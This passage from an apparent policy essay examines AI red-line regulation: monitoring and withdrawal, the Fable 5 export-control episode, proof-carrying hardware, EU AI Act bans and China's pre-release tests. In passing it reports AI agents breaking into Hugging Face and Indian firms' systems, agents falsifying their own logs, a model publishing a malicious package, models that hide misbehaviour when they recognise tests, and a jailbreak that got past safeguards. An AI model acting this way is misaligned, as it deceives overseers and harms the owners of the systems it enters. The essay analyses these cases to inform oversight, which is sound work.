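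*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. This seems a smaller risk than ignorance of biology, because existing physics describes computers and laboratory equipment very well. Engineers are more likely to overlook something about a particular device.

*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example of such an oversight. An engineer might prove from a circuit diagram that a program can't change a certain memory cell. But in a "rowhammer" attack, the program rapidly changes the cells on either side, and the electrical disturbance alters the one in the middle.

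Yudkowsky and Soares use this to explain why they do not demand a literal proof that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will be safe. They think such a proof is probably impossible in principle, and they approve of society taking justified risks. They still want developers to stop because they expect superintelligence built with present knowledge to kill everyone, a danger they compare to a car heading for a cliff rather than one that merely has faulty seatbelts.

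Yudkowsky and Soares's criticism of literal proof does not apply to a rule that accepts numerical bounds or safety cases. Their case for stopping developers depends on a confident prediction of disaster, whereas Russell would refuse a release even when nobody knew how dangerous the system was. A legislator who doubts that prediction could still support Russell's rule.

### When the law runs ahead of the technology

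Russell wants the requirement to push developers into research they would otherwise neglect. The World Economic Forum (2025) similarly expects prohibitions to encourage tools for monitoring and enforcing compliance. Lawyers call this kind of rule technology-forcing, and carmakers have responded to such rules with both invention and evasion.

In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90 percent by the 1975 model year. The companies objected that they did not have the technology. In 1973, after they went to court, the Environmental Protection Agency gave them another year but set interim limits strict enough that most 1975 cars had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution in exhaust into less harmful gases. After further delays, the full standards for the two pollutants took effect in 1980 and 1981.

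The law therefore drove invention, though more slowly than Congress had planned. But chemists already knew that catalysts could clean exhaust, and anyone with the right instrument could measure the result. An AI developer trying to prove that a language model will never break into a computer has no established method to improve and no comparable instrument.

Volkswagen later responded to strict limits by cheating. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped uncover the deception by measuring exhaust while driving.

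Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, so an honest developer could submit misleading evidence. A regulator would need measurements taken while people were using the model, like emissions measurements taken from cars on the road.

An impossible standard could also push developers toward activities the law does not cover. They might keep their most capable models for internal use, as OpenAI did with the research model that attacked Hugging Face, or publish those models' parameters from a country without the rule. Either would leave a regulator with less control than it has over a company selling access from its own servers.

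Engineering has often advanced while people used imperfect products. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, before better theory cut the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. They use this to argue for theory over trial and error. But engineers also learned from the bridges that fell, and a rule requiring proof of safety in 1870 would have prevented many of those bridges from being built. Russell could answer that some AI failures, unlike bridge collapses, might leave nobody able to learn from them.

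A government could phase in the requirement, as the United States did with interim limits on car exhaust, to avoid withdrawing every model at once. It could allow narrow systems immediately, allow general-purpose models for approved users based on a safety case, and set dates for stricter numerical bounds that models would have to meet before wider release. Developers would then have income and a reason to do the research. The dates would have to be credible, but carmakers learned in the 1970s that they could persuade Congress to postpone such deadlines.

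## Detecting violations and removing systems from the market

A regulator who approves a system based on a safety case or a numerical bound accepts that the system may still cross a red line after release. Russell proposes immediately withdrawing any system that does. Someone has to notice the behavior and decide that it is a violation, the provider has to stop the system, and investigators have to find any copies. The regulator then penalizes the provider and accepts or rejects its fix.

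### Noticing a violation

A provider can use software to monitor every exchange on its own servers. Elsewhere, detecting violations depends mostly on victims, who may not notice them. WorkOS noticed that someone was copying its records, but the Indian firms whose systems AI agents broke into in 2026 did not notice the intrusions. A victim who notices an intrusion may not know that an AI system was responsible, or whose system it was. Investigators need the provider's logs to match an intrusion to a system, and OpenAI's agents falsified some of their logs.

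An automatic monitor can apply only a test that a program can run. For example, it can check whether a machine is on a signed list, but not who owns the machine. The monitor therefore enforces a narrower rule than the law sets, and somebody has to investigate the remaining cases.

False alarms are the other difficulty. As an invented example, suppose a service answers a billion queries a day and 1,000 of the answers are violations. A monitor that catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would raise about 990 true alarms and a million false ones every day. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take more than 10,000 full-time reviewers.

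A second monitor can reduce the number of alarms people have to review. Anthropic screens every exchange with a classifier that needs little compute and sends only the flagged ones to a slower, more accurate classifier. If a second classifier in the example had the same error rates as the first, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, about 1,000 false alarms and 980 true ones would remain, which about 21 people could review.

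How broadly a monitor should define a violation depends on what happens when it detects one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A user whose request is wrongly blocked gets an answer from an older model. If a false alarm shut down the whole service, every user would lose access. So a provider can use a broad test for blocking a request, but needs a narrow one for automatically shutting down the service.

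The provider's staff will usually be the first to look at an alarm, and they have an interest in finding that nothing happened. A regulator would need to see at least a sample of the alarms they dismissed.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, which the US government later forced off the market. The model had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. After the release, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury secretary.

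On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic in an "is informed" letter that it needed a license to give any foreign national access to either model. Such letters let the department impose an export license requirement on one company without first making a public rule. Bloomberg published the letter four days later, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines it. The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia and China, and a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

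The letter fit export-control law poorly because it covered all foreign nationals and identified no military-intelligence use. It was also unclear whether the government could treat access as an export, since someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers, not the model itself. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face and noted that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. A lawsuit filed on June 23 challenged the department's position.

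Stopping the models was easy. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

Deciding whether to stop them went much worse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit, but the government left those models on the market.

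Fable 5 had not clearly crossed Russell's line against breaking into computers either, since it had found flaws at a user's request but had not entered anyone's system. A regulator would have needed a separate line against helping with attacks, and a way to judge whether this help was serious enough to cross it. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks from CJS-0 to CJS-4. The rating depends on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A regulator could use such a scale to decide how urgently to act, though the scale would also apply to models made by the companies drafting it.

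Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, government researchers tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Under Russell's rule, Anthropic would have had to show that the violation would never recur. The new classifier does not block every attempt, so a persistent user would eventually get through. Anthropic said the answers that got through wouldn't be detailed enough to help an attacker. But the 99 percent figure covers only one technique, and the company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. A regulator who insisted on proof would have kept Fable 5 off the market.

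### Copies and penalties

Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so nobody had to search for copies. But an agent that has entered other people's machines may have left software running there. For example, 15 outside computers ran the malicious package that Mythos 5 had published, and switching off the model would not have removed the package. Russell's termination obligation covers such software as well as copies of the system.

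To clean up, a provider needs a record of everything its agent installed. It also needs permission to enter the affected machines, or it will commit the same offense as the agent. A court can grant this permission. In 2021, the FBI obtained a warrant to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of privately owned Microsoft Exchange servers in the United States.

Withdrawal from the market already costs a provider its sales, so the size of the fine matters less. A fine has more effect when the provider has no sales to lose, as with a research model it never intended to sell.

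### Models that anyone can download

A provider can't switch off an open-weight model on other people's computers, which is why Russell wanted every copy to register itself and carry termination code that a regulator could activate. This fails because the published model is a file of numbers that a separate program loads and runs. The registration and termination code would have to be part of that program, and anyone can write another program without it. A developer could instead train the model to stop working without a valid registration, but further training could remove this behavior, as it removes guardrails. A computer with no internet connection would never receive the order to terminate. A thief who obtained the regulator's key could shut down every copy that did comply, including one running in a hospital.

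A regulator could still order websites to take down the file and cloud companies to stop running it. This would cut off most casual users, but not people who already had a copy and their own hardware. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that open models on consumer hardware will eventually pose the risks that only the most advanced systems pose today.

### Hardware that checks for proof

Russell's fallback is for governments to require chipmakers to build chips that check each program before running it. It relies on the fact that very few companies make advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. In his July 2023 testimony, Russell described this as a switch from machines that run anything not known to be malicious to machines that run only what is known to be safe. At first, the chips could check for an authorized producer's digital signature, as many browsers already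 do. He thought the most robust version would require each program to carry its own proof of safety.

The computer scientist George Necula described this method, proof-carrying code, in 1997. Suppose a computer accepts programs from strangers and has a table with 64 entries, numbered 0 to 63. Its safety policy forbids programs to read anything outside the table. A stranger's program contains the instruction "read entry *i*". The computer goes through the code and works out what must be true for the program to obey the policy, which is that whenever the program reaches that instruction,

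0 ≤ *i* ≤ 63.

The program's author has to supply a proof of this statement. The proof might rely on an earlier line that stops the program if *i* is out of range. The computer checks that each step of the proof follows from the code and the rules of logic, and runs the program only if the proof is complete. The author does the work of finding a proof, which can be hard, but checking it is quick and mechanical.

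If somebody deletes the earlier line, the old proof no longer matches the code and the computer won't run the program. This is an advantage over self-registration, because removing the safety feature also makes the program unusable on any machine that checks the proof.

However, the program that runs a language model consists largely of multiplications, and its developer could prove that it never reads outside its own memory. The same program can run a harmless translation model or one that breaks into computers, depending on the numbers it loads. To enforce a red line, the chip would have to check a proof about those numbers, and nobody can produce one for a large language model. A proof about the software around the model, such as a limit on which machines it may contact, is much more realistic.

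Users could also get around the check. A spreadsheet program can multiply numbers, so a user could run a forbidden model slowly inside an approved spreadsheet. Older computers would still run any program. Hobbyists have repeatedly broken the protections on game consoles that accept only signed programs. Russell himself called the switch a "huge lift" for governments, industry and users.

If the technical problems were solved, the system would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. An authority that approves software producers could refuse to approve the maker of an encrypted messaging app. A register of copies would show which models each person runs. Russell preferred proofs partly because they don't require a licensing authority, but someone would still write the safety policy and could change it later. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball makes a similar objection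 to licensing AI at all, calling it "too deep a concentration of power over too fundamental and diffuse a technology".

Governments could limit the requirement to chips sold for data centers. This would exempt personal computers and still cover the most capable models, at least until those models can run on a personal computer.

### What US rules require

The table lists the main measures that apply to advanced AI models in the United States, and two California bills as introduced. None of these prohibits a named behavior.

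| Measure | Main requirement | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department letter, June 2026 | A license before foreigners could use two models | Export control |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Government access to models for up to 30 days before release | Voluntary testing |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, September 2026 | Internal controls that an outside auditor reviews | Voluntary audit |
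| California SB 53 | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents | Disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | A published safety framework and reports of incidents within 72 hours | Disclosure |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits of frontier developers | Audit |
| California SB 813 (2025 bill) | State approval of private bodies that certify AI models | Optional certification |
| California AB 1405 (2025 bill) | Registration of AI auditors and rules on their independence | Rules for auditors |

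New York came closest to a ban. In 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this provision. Even the original provision concerned a model's overall risk, which Russell had tried to avoid asking regulators to judge.

The Joint Commitment is a voluntary accord between leading AI companies and the White House. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* explains that each company makes an internal team responsible for its controls and has a board committee oversee that team. The company chooses its own auditor, who needs no government license. Because the promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish a company that breaks them. But the promises concern controls rather than model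 behavior, so a company could keep all of them and still have a model that breaks into a hospital's computer systems.

The FTC was also reportedly investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. The FTC's main statute forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, so the commission would have to show that OpenAI had engaged in one, and the break-in alone would not be enough.

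In practice, the federal government has more power over releases than its rules suggest. The June executive order states that it must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, as the Hoover Institution notes. But that same month the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and *What Should Be Done* argues that the order created an involuntary licensing system. The White House has kept the framework for testing models secret. Emil Michael, an official on its AI task force, has said it would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

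Critics fear that an administration could use such powers against a model for its politics. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, De Mooy (2026) asks for published thresholds. She points out that export rules have long stated publicly how strong encryption must be before controls apply, while the government's assessment methods stay classified. A statute that listed prohibited behaviors would also make the standard public, and would make it harder to remove a model for any other reason. Even people who mainly distrust the government therefore have a good reason to support red lines.

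Such a statute would have to get past a president who opposes binding AI rules. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He sees signs that mandatory incident reports and "kill switches" might attract that many votes after the November 2026 elections. Both would help with enforcement, but lawmakers would still have to define which behavior requires a shutdown.

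### When the regulator depends on the company

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the Boeing 737 MAX before its two crashes, lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work because they know the aircraft best and the agency has too few engineers. In an early safety assessment, Boeing wrote that the system that pushed the plane's nose down could move the tail surface by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change before certification.

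The agency was slow to act even when it had its own evidence. After the first crash, in October 2018, an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came in March 2019, and the United States grounded the plane three days later, after most other countries had done so. It did not let the plane return to service until November 2020.

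An AI regulator might depend on companies even more, since they employ most of the people who understand the systems and own the computers that run them. In the Fable 5 case, the government acted on a report from Amazon and then relied heavily on Anthropic for the fix. Rasser calls it "the very definition of capture" when unvalidated corporate claims decide public outcomes. He wants Congress to create a review agency with its own resources, safeguards against industry influence, and emergency powers less drastic than an export ban.

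*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues for a new expert agency. Several AI executives have instead backed a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerage firms and gets its money from them. An industry body could probably hire engineers faster and pay them more, but its budget would come from the companies it might have to shut down.

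In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy AI in ways that independent auditors can check. An audit's value depends on what the auditor may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. It finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features standard in more established industries.

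The 737 MAX had passed an elaborate process too, so a regulator also needs to test systems itself. To test an AI system, it needs its own copy of the model, or secure access to one, and enough computing power to run it. Aviation has a further safeguard in the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes in the United States. The board is separate from the FAA, so it has no earlier approval to defend.

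## Laws that already bar AI behaviors in the EU and China

None of the US measures prohibits a named AI behavior, but the European Union has banned certain AI practices by name since February 2025. Since August 2023, China has required companies to test generative AI services before offering them to the public. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* cites both as early examples of red lines, and each contains part of what Russell proposed. Most of the EU bans concern how AI is used, and authorities have to prove a breach. China requires companies to provide evidence before release, but it mainly concerns what a chatbot says, and a service can pass with one bad answer in ten.

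### The eight original bans

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, listed eight practices when it began to apply on February 2, 2025.

| Practice | Conditions | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques distort someone's decision and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to | None listed |
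| Exploiting vulnerability | The system exploits age, disability or a social or economic situation, with similar distortion and harm | None listed |
| Social scoring | A score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or treatment out of proportion to the conduct | None listed |
| Predicting crime | The prediction rests only on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment already based on verifiable facts |
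| Building face databases | The system collects faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | None listed |
| Inferring emotions | The person is at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by biometric data | The aim is to infer race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Labeling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Live biometric identification | Police use it in publicly accessible places | Searches for victims and missing people, imminent threats, and suspects in certain serious crimes |

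The list has little in common with Russell's. It omits self-replication, breaking into computers and helping with weapons. Most of the entries concern what people do with a system, and several bar a company from selling a system only if the sale is "for this specific purpose". For example, a general-purpose model that can recognize emotions is legal, but an employer may not use it to monitor its staff's moods.

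Live biometric identification is the only entry that involves permission in advance. A police force needs a binding decision from a judge or an independent authority before each use, although in an emergency it may start first and apply within 24 hours. The judge or authority may agree only if the evidence shows that the use is necessary and proportionate, so the police bear the burden of proof. But they only have to justify each use, and nobody has to show how the system will behave.

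### How the Commission interprets the manipulation ban

The manipulation ban comes closest to a behavioral red line. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- someone sells the system, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques;
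- the techniques substantially distort a person's behavior, so that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made;
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a chatbot calls an elderly man in a synthetic version of his granddaughter's voice and persuades him to transfer his savings. This meets all four conditions because someone used the system, it deceived him, he made a payment he would not otherwise have made, and he lost his savings. The guidelines give a similar example of a chatbot that poses as a friend or relative.

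Suppose an ordinary chatbot invents a departure time and the man misses his train. He has again acted on false information, but under the guidelines a system that only incidentally makes things up may fall outside the ban. This is more likely if the provider has told users about the problem, built in safeguards to reduce it, and kept the system out of sensitive settings such as health care. Missing a train is also unlikely to count as significant harm.

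Under the guidelines, the ban can also apply to manipulation that neither the provider nor the user intended, which matches the definition of a behavioral red line. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they get better ratings from the people who train it.

One of the Commission's examples is a system that learns to recognize when someone is evaluating it, suppresses its bad behavior, and resumes it afterwards. It presumably deceives the testers, who might then approve a product they would otherwise have rejected. The guidelines say the ban may cover such a system if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so a developer could break the law with a model that had passed every test.

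But the guidelines require much less of developers than Russell would. Providers should take "effective and verifiable measures" against foreseeable prohibited behavior and misuse, as far as is feasible and proportionate. Russell would keep a system off the market if no feasible measure was good enough. The guidelines are also not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

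The requirement of significant harm limits the ban further. A shopping assistant that tricked thousands of people into buying a slightly more expensive phone case might break consumer law, but probably not Article 5. To stop a system before anyone gets hurt, a regulator has to predict what people will do after it deceives them. This is much harder than checking whether the system has accessed a machine that isn't on a signed list.

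### Penalties and the burden of proof

A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to 35 million euros, or up to 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds 500 million euros. Because these are the largest fines in the AI Act, the European Commission concludes that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. A drawback of such severe penalties is that officials may hesitate to apply a ban in doubtful cases, which Russell's rule would decide against the company.

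National market surveillance authorities, which also police other unsafe products, enforce the bans. They can act on their own initiative or after a complaint. Since July 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been solely responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions.

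*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which gave the AI Office this role, also sets out the procedure. The office may open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It can inspect offices, order a company to keep documents, and demand access to an AI system and explanations of it. It must send the company its preliminary findings before it can formally decide that a breach occurred. If it finds no grounds for such a decision, it closes the case.

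These powers partly offset the company's advantage in knowledge, and a company can be fined just for giving misleading answers. But if the evidence remains unclear, the product stays on sale.

The Act does require advance evidence for some systems that it permits, though it requires none about whether a chatbot manipulates people. A company selling a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, has to document that the system meets rules on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Many companies will assess themselves, but some products need an outside assessment. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

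Authorities have been able to impose fines since August 2025, but no fine for breaching Article 5 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Member states were slow to set up the bodies that supervise the Act. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualized images of real people. It did so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because Article 5 did not yet deal specifically with such images.

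### The ban on intimate imagery and child abuse material

Two bans added to Article 5 began to apply on December 2, 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, neither was in the Commission's November 2025 proposal. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both asked for a ban in March 2026, and it became law in July.

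A provider breaks the new rules if it sells a system whose purpose is to make such material. It also breaks them if it sells a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes the material without significant technical modification, and that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. A user breaks the rules only by generating the material on purpose.

| Case | Is the provider in breach? |
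|---|---|
| An app sold for undressing people in photos without their consent | Yes, because this is its purpose |
| A general image generator that does so on a plain request and has no filters | Yes |
| The same generator with the best available safeguards, which one user evades with a new trick | Probably not, if the provider then deals with the flaw |
| An open-weight model that someone has extensively retrained to make such images | Probably not, because the retraining is a significant modification |

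The second case comes much closer to a behavioral red line than most of the original bans. The provider is in breach because of what its system does, even if it never wanted the images and its terms of use forbid them. The law still allows providers to develop systems that can generate realistic bodies, as long as safeguards control the output.

The European Union also did some of the defining that campaigners for other red lines have postponed. The ban covers only realistic images, so a cartoon does not count. Brightening an existing intimate photo or changing its background is allowed, but exposing more of the body is not. Mammograms and virtual fitting rooms remain legal if the person consents or no intimate parts are exposed. In comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), Ireland had supported the ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

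The word "reproducible" makes the rule easier to test, because an inspector can enter the same request again and check the output. But testing for child abuse material can itself produce illegal material. The ban therefore makes an exception where national law provides a defense, and the preamble says this includes legitimate compliance testing. A red line against helping with weapons would need a similar exception, or the people testing compliance might break the law themselves.

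The law is less clear about how good the safeguards have to be. The article requires them to "reliably prevent" the material. The preamble accepts safeguards that match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of it, but neither gives a number. Suppose people ask an image generator to undress someone 100,000 times a day, and its filters stop 99.99 percent of these requests. Ten people a day would still become victims, and a court would have to decide whether the reduction was sufficient.

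A standard based on the state of the art becomes stricter as the best companies improve. But it also allows products to stay on sale when even the best safeguards are poor, which Russell's standard would not allow.

"Demonstrably" suggests that a provider should be able to produce evidence, and a careful provider will keep its test results in case the AI Office asks for them. But it does not have to submit them or get a regulator's approval before releasing the system. So although the new ban covers unintended behavior, as Russell wanted, it does not move the burden of proof to the developer.

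It is also unclear how far a developer is responsible for an open-weight model that others modify. A hobbyist can often change what an image model produces by adding a small file of extra parameters, which takes little skill if someone else has already made the file. If adding the file counts as a significant technical modification, the developer is responsible only for the model as published. Otherwise, the developer might have to remove the ability to produce prohibited images from the model itself. The preamble says only that corrective measures should take account of how the provider released the system.

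### Duties for the most capable models

The AI Act deals with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control in a different chapter, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The preamble mentions models "making copies of themselves" as a risk for the developer to assess, not as a prohibited act.

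The developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. A threshold based on the amount of computing works much like a capability threshold, although computing is only a rough measure of what the model can do.

The chapter puts the burden of proof on developers in two places. A developer whose model exceeds the computing limit can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but it must substantiate the argument, and the duties apply if the Commission is not convinced. A developer can show compliance by following an approved code of practice. Otherwise, it must demonstrate another adequate way to comply.

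Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, agree to consider four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each company sets criteria for how much risk is acceptable and promises not to go ahead with a model that fails them. It also sends the AI Office a report, normally by the time it releases the model, explaining why the risk is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

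This report resembles a safety case, and the company has to write it even if no one suspects a problem. But the company sets the criteria and decides whether it has met them. The AI Office can object, though the company does not have to wait for its approval before release. Following the code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, so the Commission may still find a breach.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine for breaching these duties, including for neglecting the risk that a model escapes human control, is 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.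 The maximum fine for selling an undressing app is more than twice as high.

These rules would not have covered most of the attack on Hugging Face, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The reporting duty covers serious incidents involving a model already on sale, as GPT-5.6 Sol was, but it applies only after the harm has occurred.

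### China's tests before release

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, the company cannot launch until the regulator accepts its filing, so the system works much like pre-deployment approval. By the end of 2024, the regulator had accepted 302 services.

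TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, explains how to do the assessment. It lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
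|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers acceptable? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Does the service refuse questions it should refuse? | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Does it answer questions it should answer? | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

The company must also check its training data. People inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must pass. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98 percent of that must pass. GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard with essentially the same testing scheme, took effect in November 2025.

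A service can pass the first test with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. Because the test uses a sample, the true failure rate on such questions could be about 12 percent. At that rate, a service that received a million similar questions a day would give about 120,000 unacceptable answers. The second test allows 15 failures in 300, so the true failure rate could be about 8 percent.

The test is weaker if a developer can repeat it and submit the best result. A service with a true failure rate of 11 percent would pass on a random sample of 1,000 questions about one time in six. If its developer could submit the best of five samples, it would pass about 60 percent of the time. A regulator could prevent this by drawing the sample itself or by recording every attempt.

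A stricter pass mark would be of limited help, partly because the company writes the test questions itself. Even a perfect score on 1,000 questions is consistent with a failure rate of nearly 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that Chinese providers must demonstrate that their models "will not produce prohibited content", though the pass marks require much less. China is good evidence that a government can make hundreds of companies submit test results before release without shutting down its AI industry. But its companies can comply because the standard tolerates failures, which would be unacceptable if a failure meant producing a bioweapon protocol or carrying out a break-in.

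The third test, for unnecessary refusals, is worth copying because a chatbot that refused everything would pass the second test and be useless. Its question bank includes harmless questions about China's political system, history and culture, and about topics such as health and gender. Russell's proposal has no such requirement, so a regulator applying it might approve a service that avoids dangerous biology by refusing to discuss biology at all.

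TC260-003 also advises companies to be careful with AI that may be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for the use of AI in making malware and biological or chemical weapons. This is close to a list of behavioral red lines, but the document sets no separate question bank, sample size or pass mark for these dangers. A company can therefore complete all the numerical tests without measuring whether its agent copies itself.

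### When the prohibited behavior is political speech

The strictest tests concern political content. The first group of risks includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, damaging China's image and undermining national unity, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. The last item in the group is any other content that the law prohibits, so the government can extend the list without changing the standard.

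Freedom House, a US organization that monitors political rights, reported in *Freedom on the Net 2023* that chatbots from Chinese companies had refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre and repeated the Communist Party's claims about Taiwan. It warned that governments were using AI to make censorship faster and harder to notice. Critics of censorship can conclude more broadly that a state which must approve every model before release will eventually use this power to decide what people may read. A regulator who controls the release of chatbots can have their answers changed before anyone sees them, without having to find and delete each forbidden article as an ordinary censor does.

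The control is weaker for open-weight models because others can retrain them. In February 2025 the US company Perplexity published a retrained version of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, that answers questions the original avoided. People concerned about censorship welcomed this, but retraining can also remove a model's refusal to help with weapons.

The critics' case against advance approval is strong when the list of prohibited behaviors is open-ended and includes opinions. It is weaker against a rule on self-replication, because stopping a program from installing itself on somebody else's server gives a government little power over political debate. Several other proposed prohibitions fall between these two. Defamation is the most worrying, since politicians in many countries already use defamation law against journalists. If developers had to prove in advance that a chatbot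 would never defame anyone, the easiest way to comply would be to make it refuse to say anything bad about powerful people.

A legislature could reduce the danger by requiring advance proof only for a short, closed list of actions and leaving defamation to the courts after publication. A ban on detailed help with weapons would still restrict information, so someone independent of the government would need to check what the system refuses. China's third test offers a way to do this. An outside body could maintain a bank of legitimate questions, including ones that criticize the government running the approval system, and publish how many each approved model refuses.

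## Red lines in scientists' statements and at the United Nations

The EU and China wrote their rules for their own markets, but an AI agent can break into a computer in a country whose regulators don't know it exists. The models that entered Indian firms' systems in 2026 reportedly came from American companies, and India had no say in how those companies tested them. Scientists from China and the West had been asking for common red lines since 2023. In 2025, a campaign with many more signatures took the request to the United Nations, but its text left out the burden of proof.

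### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

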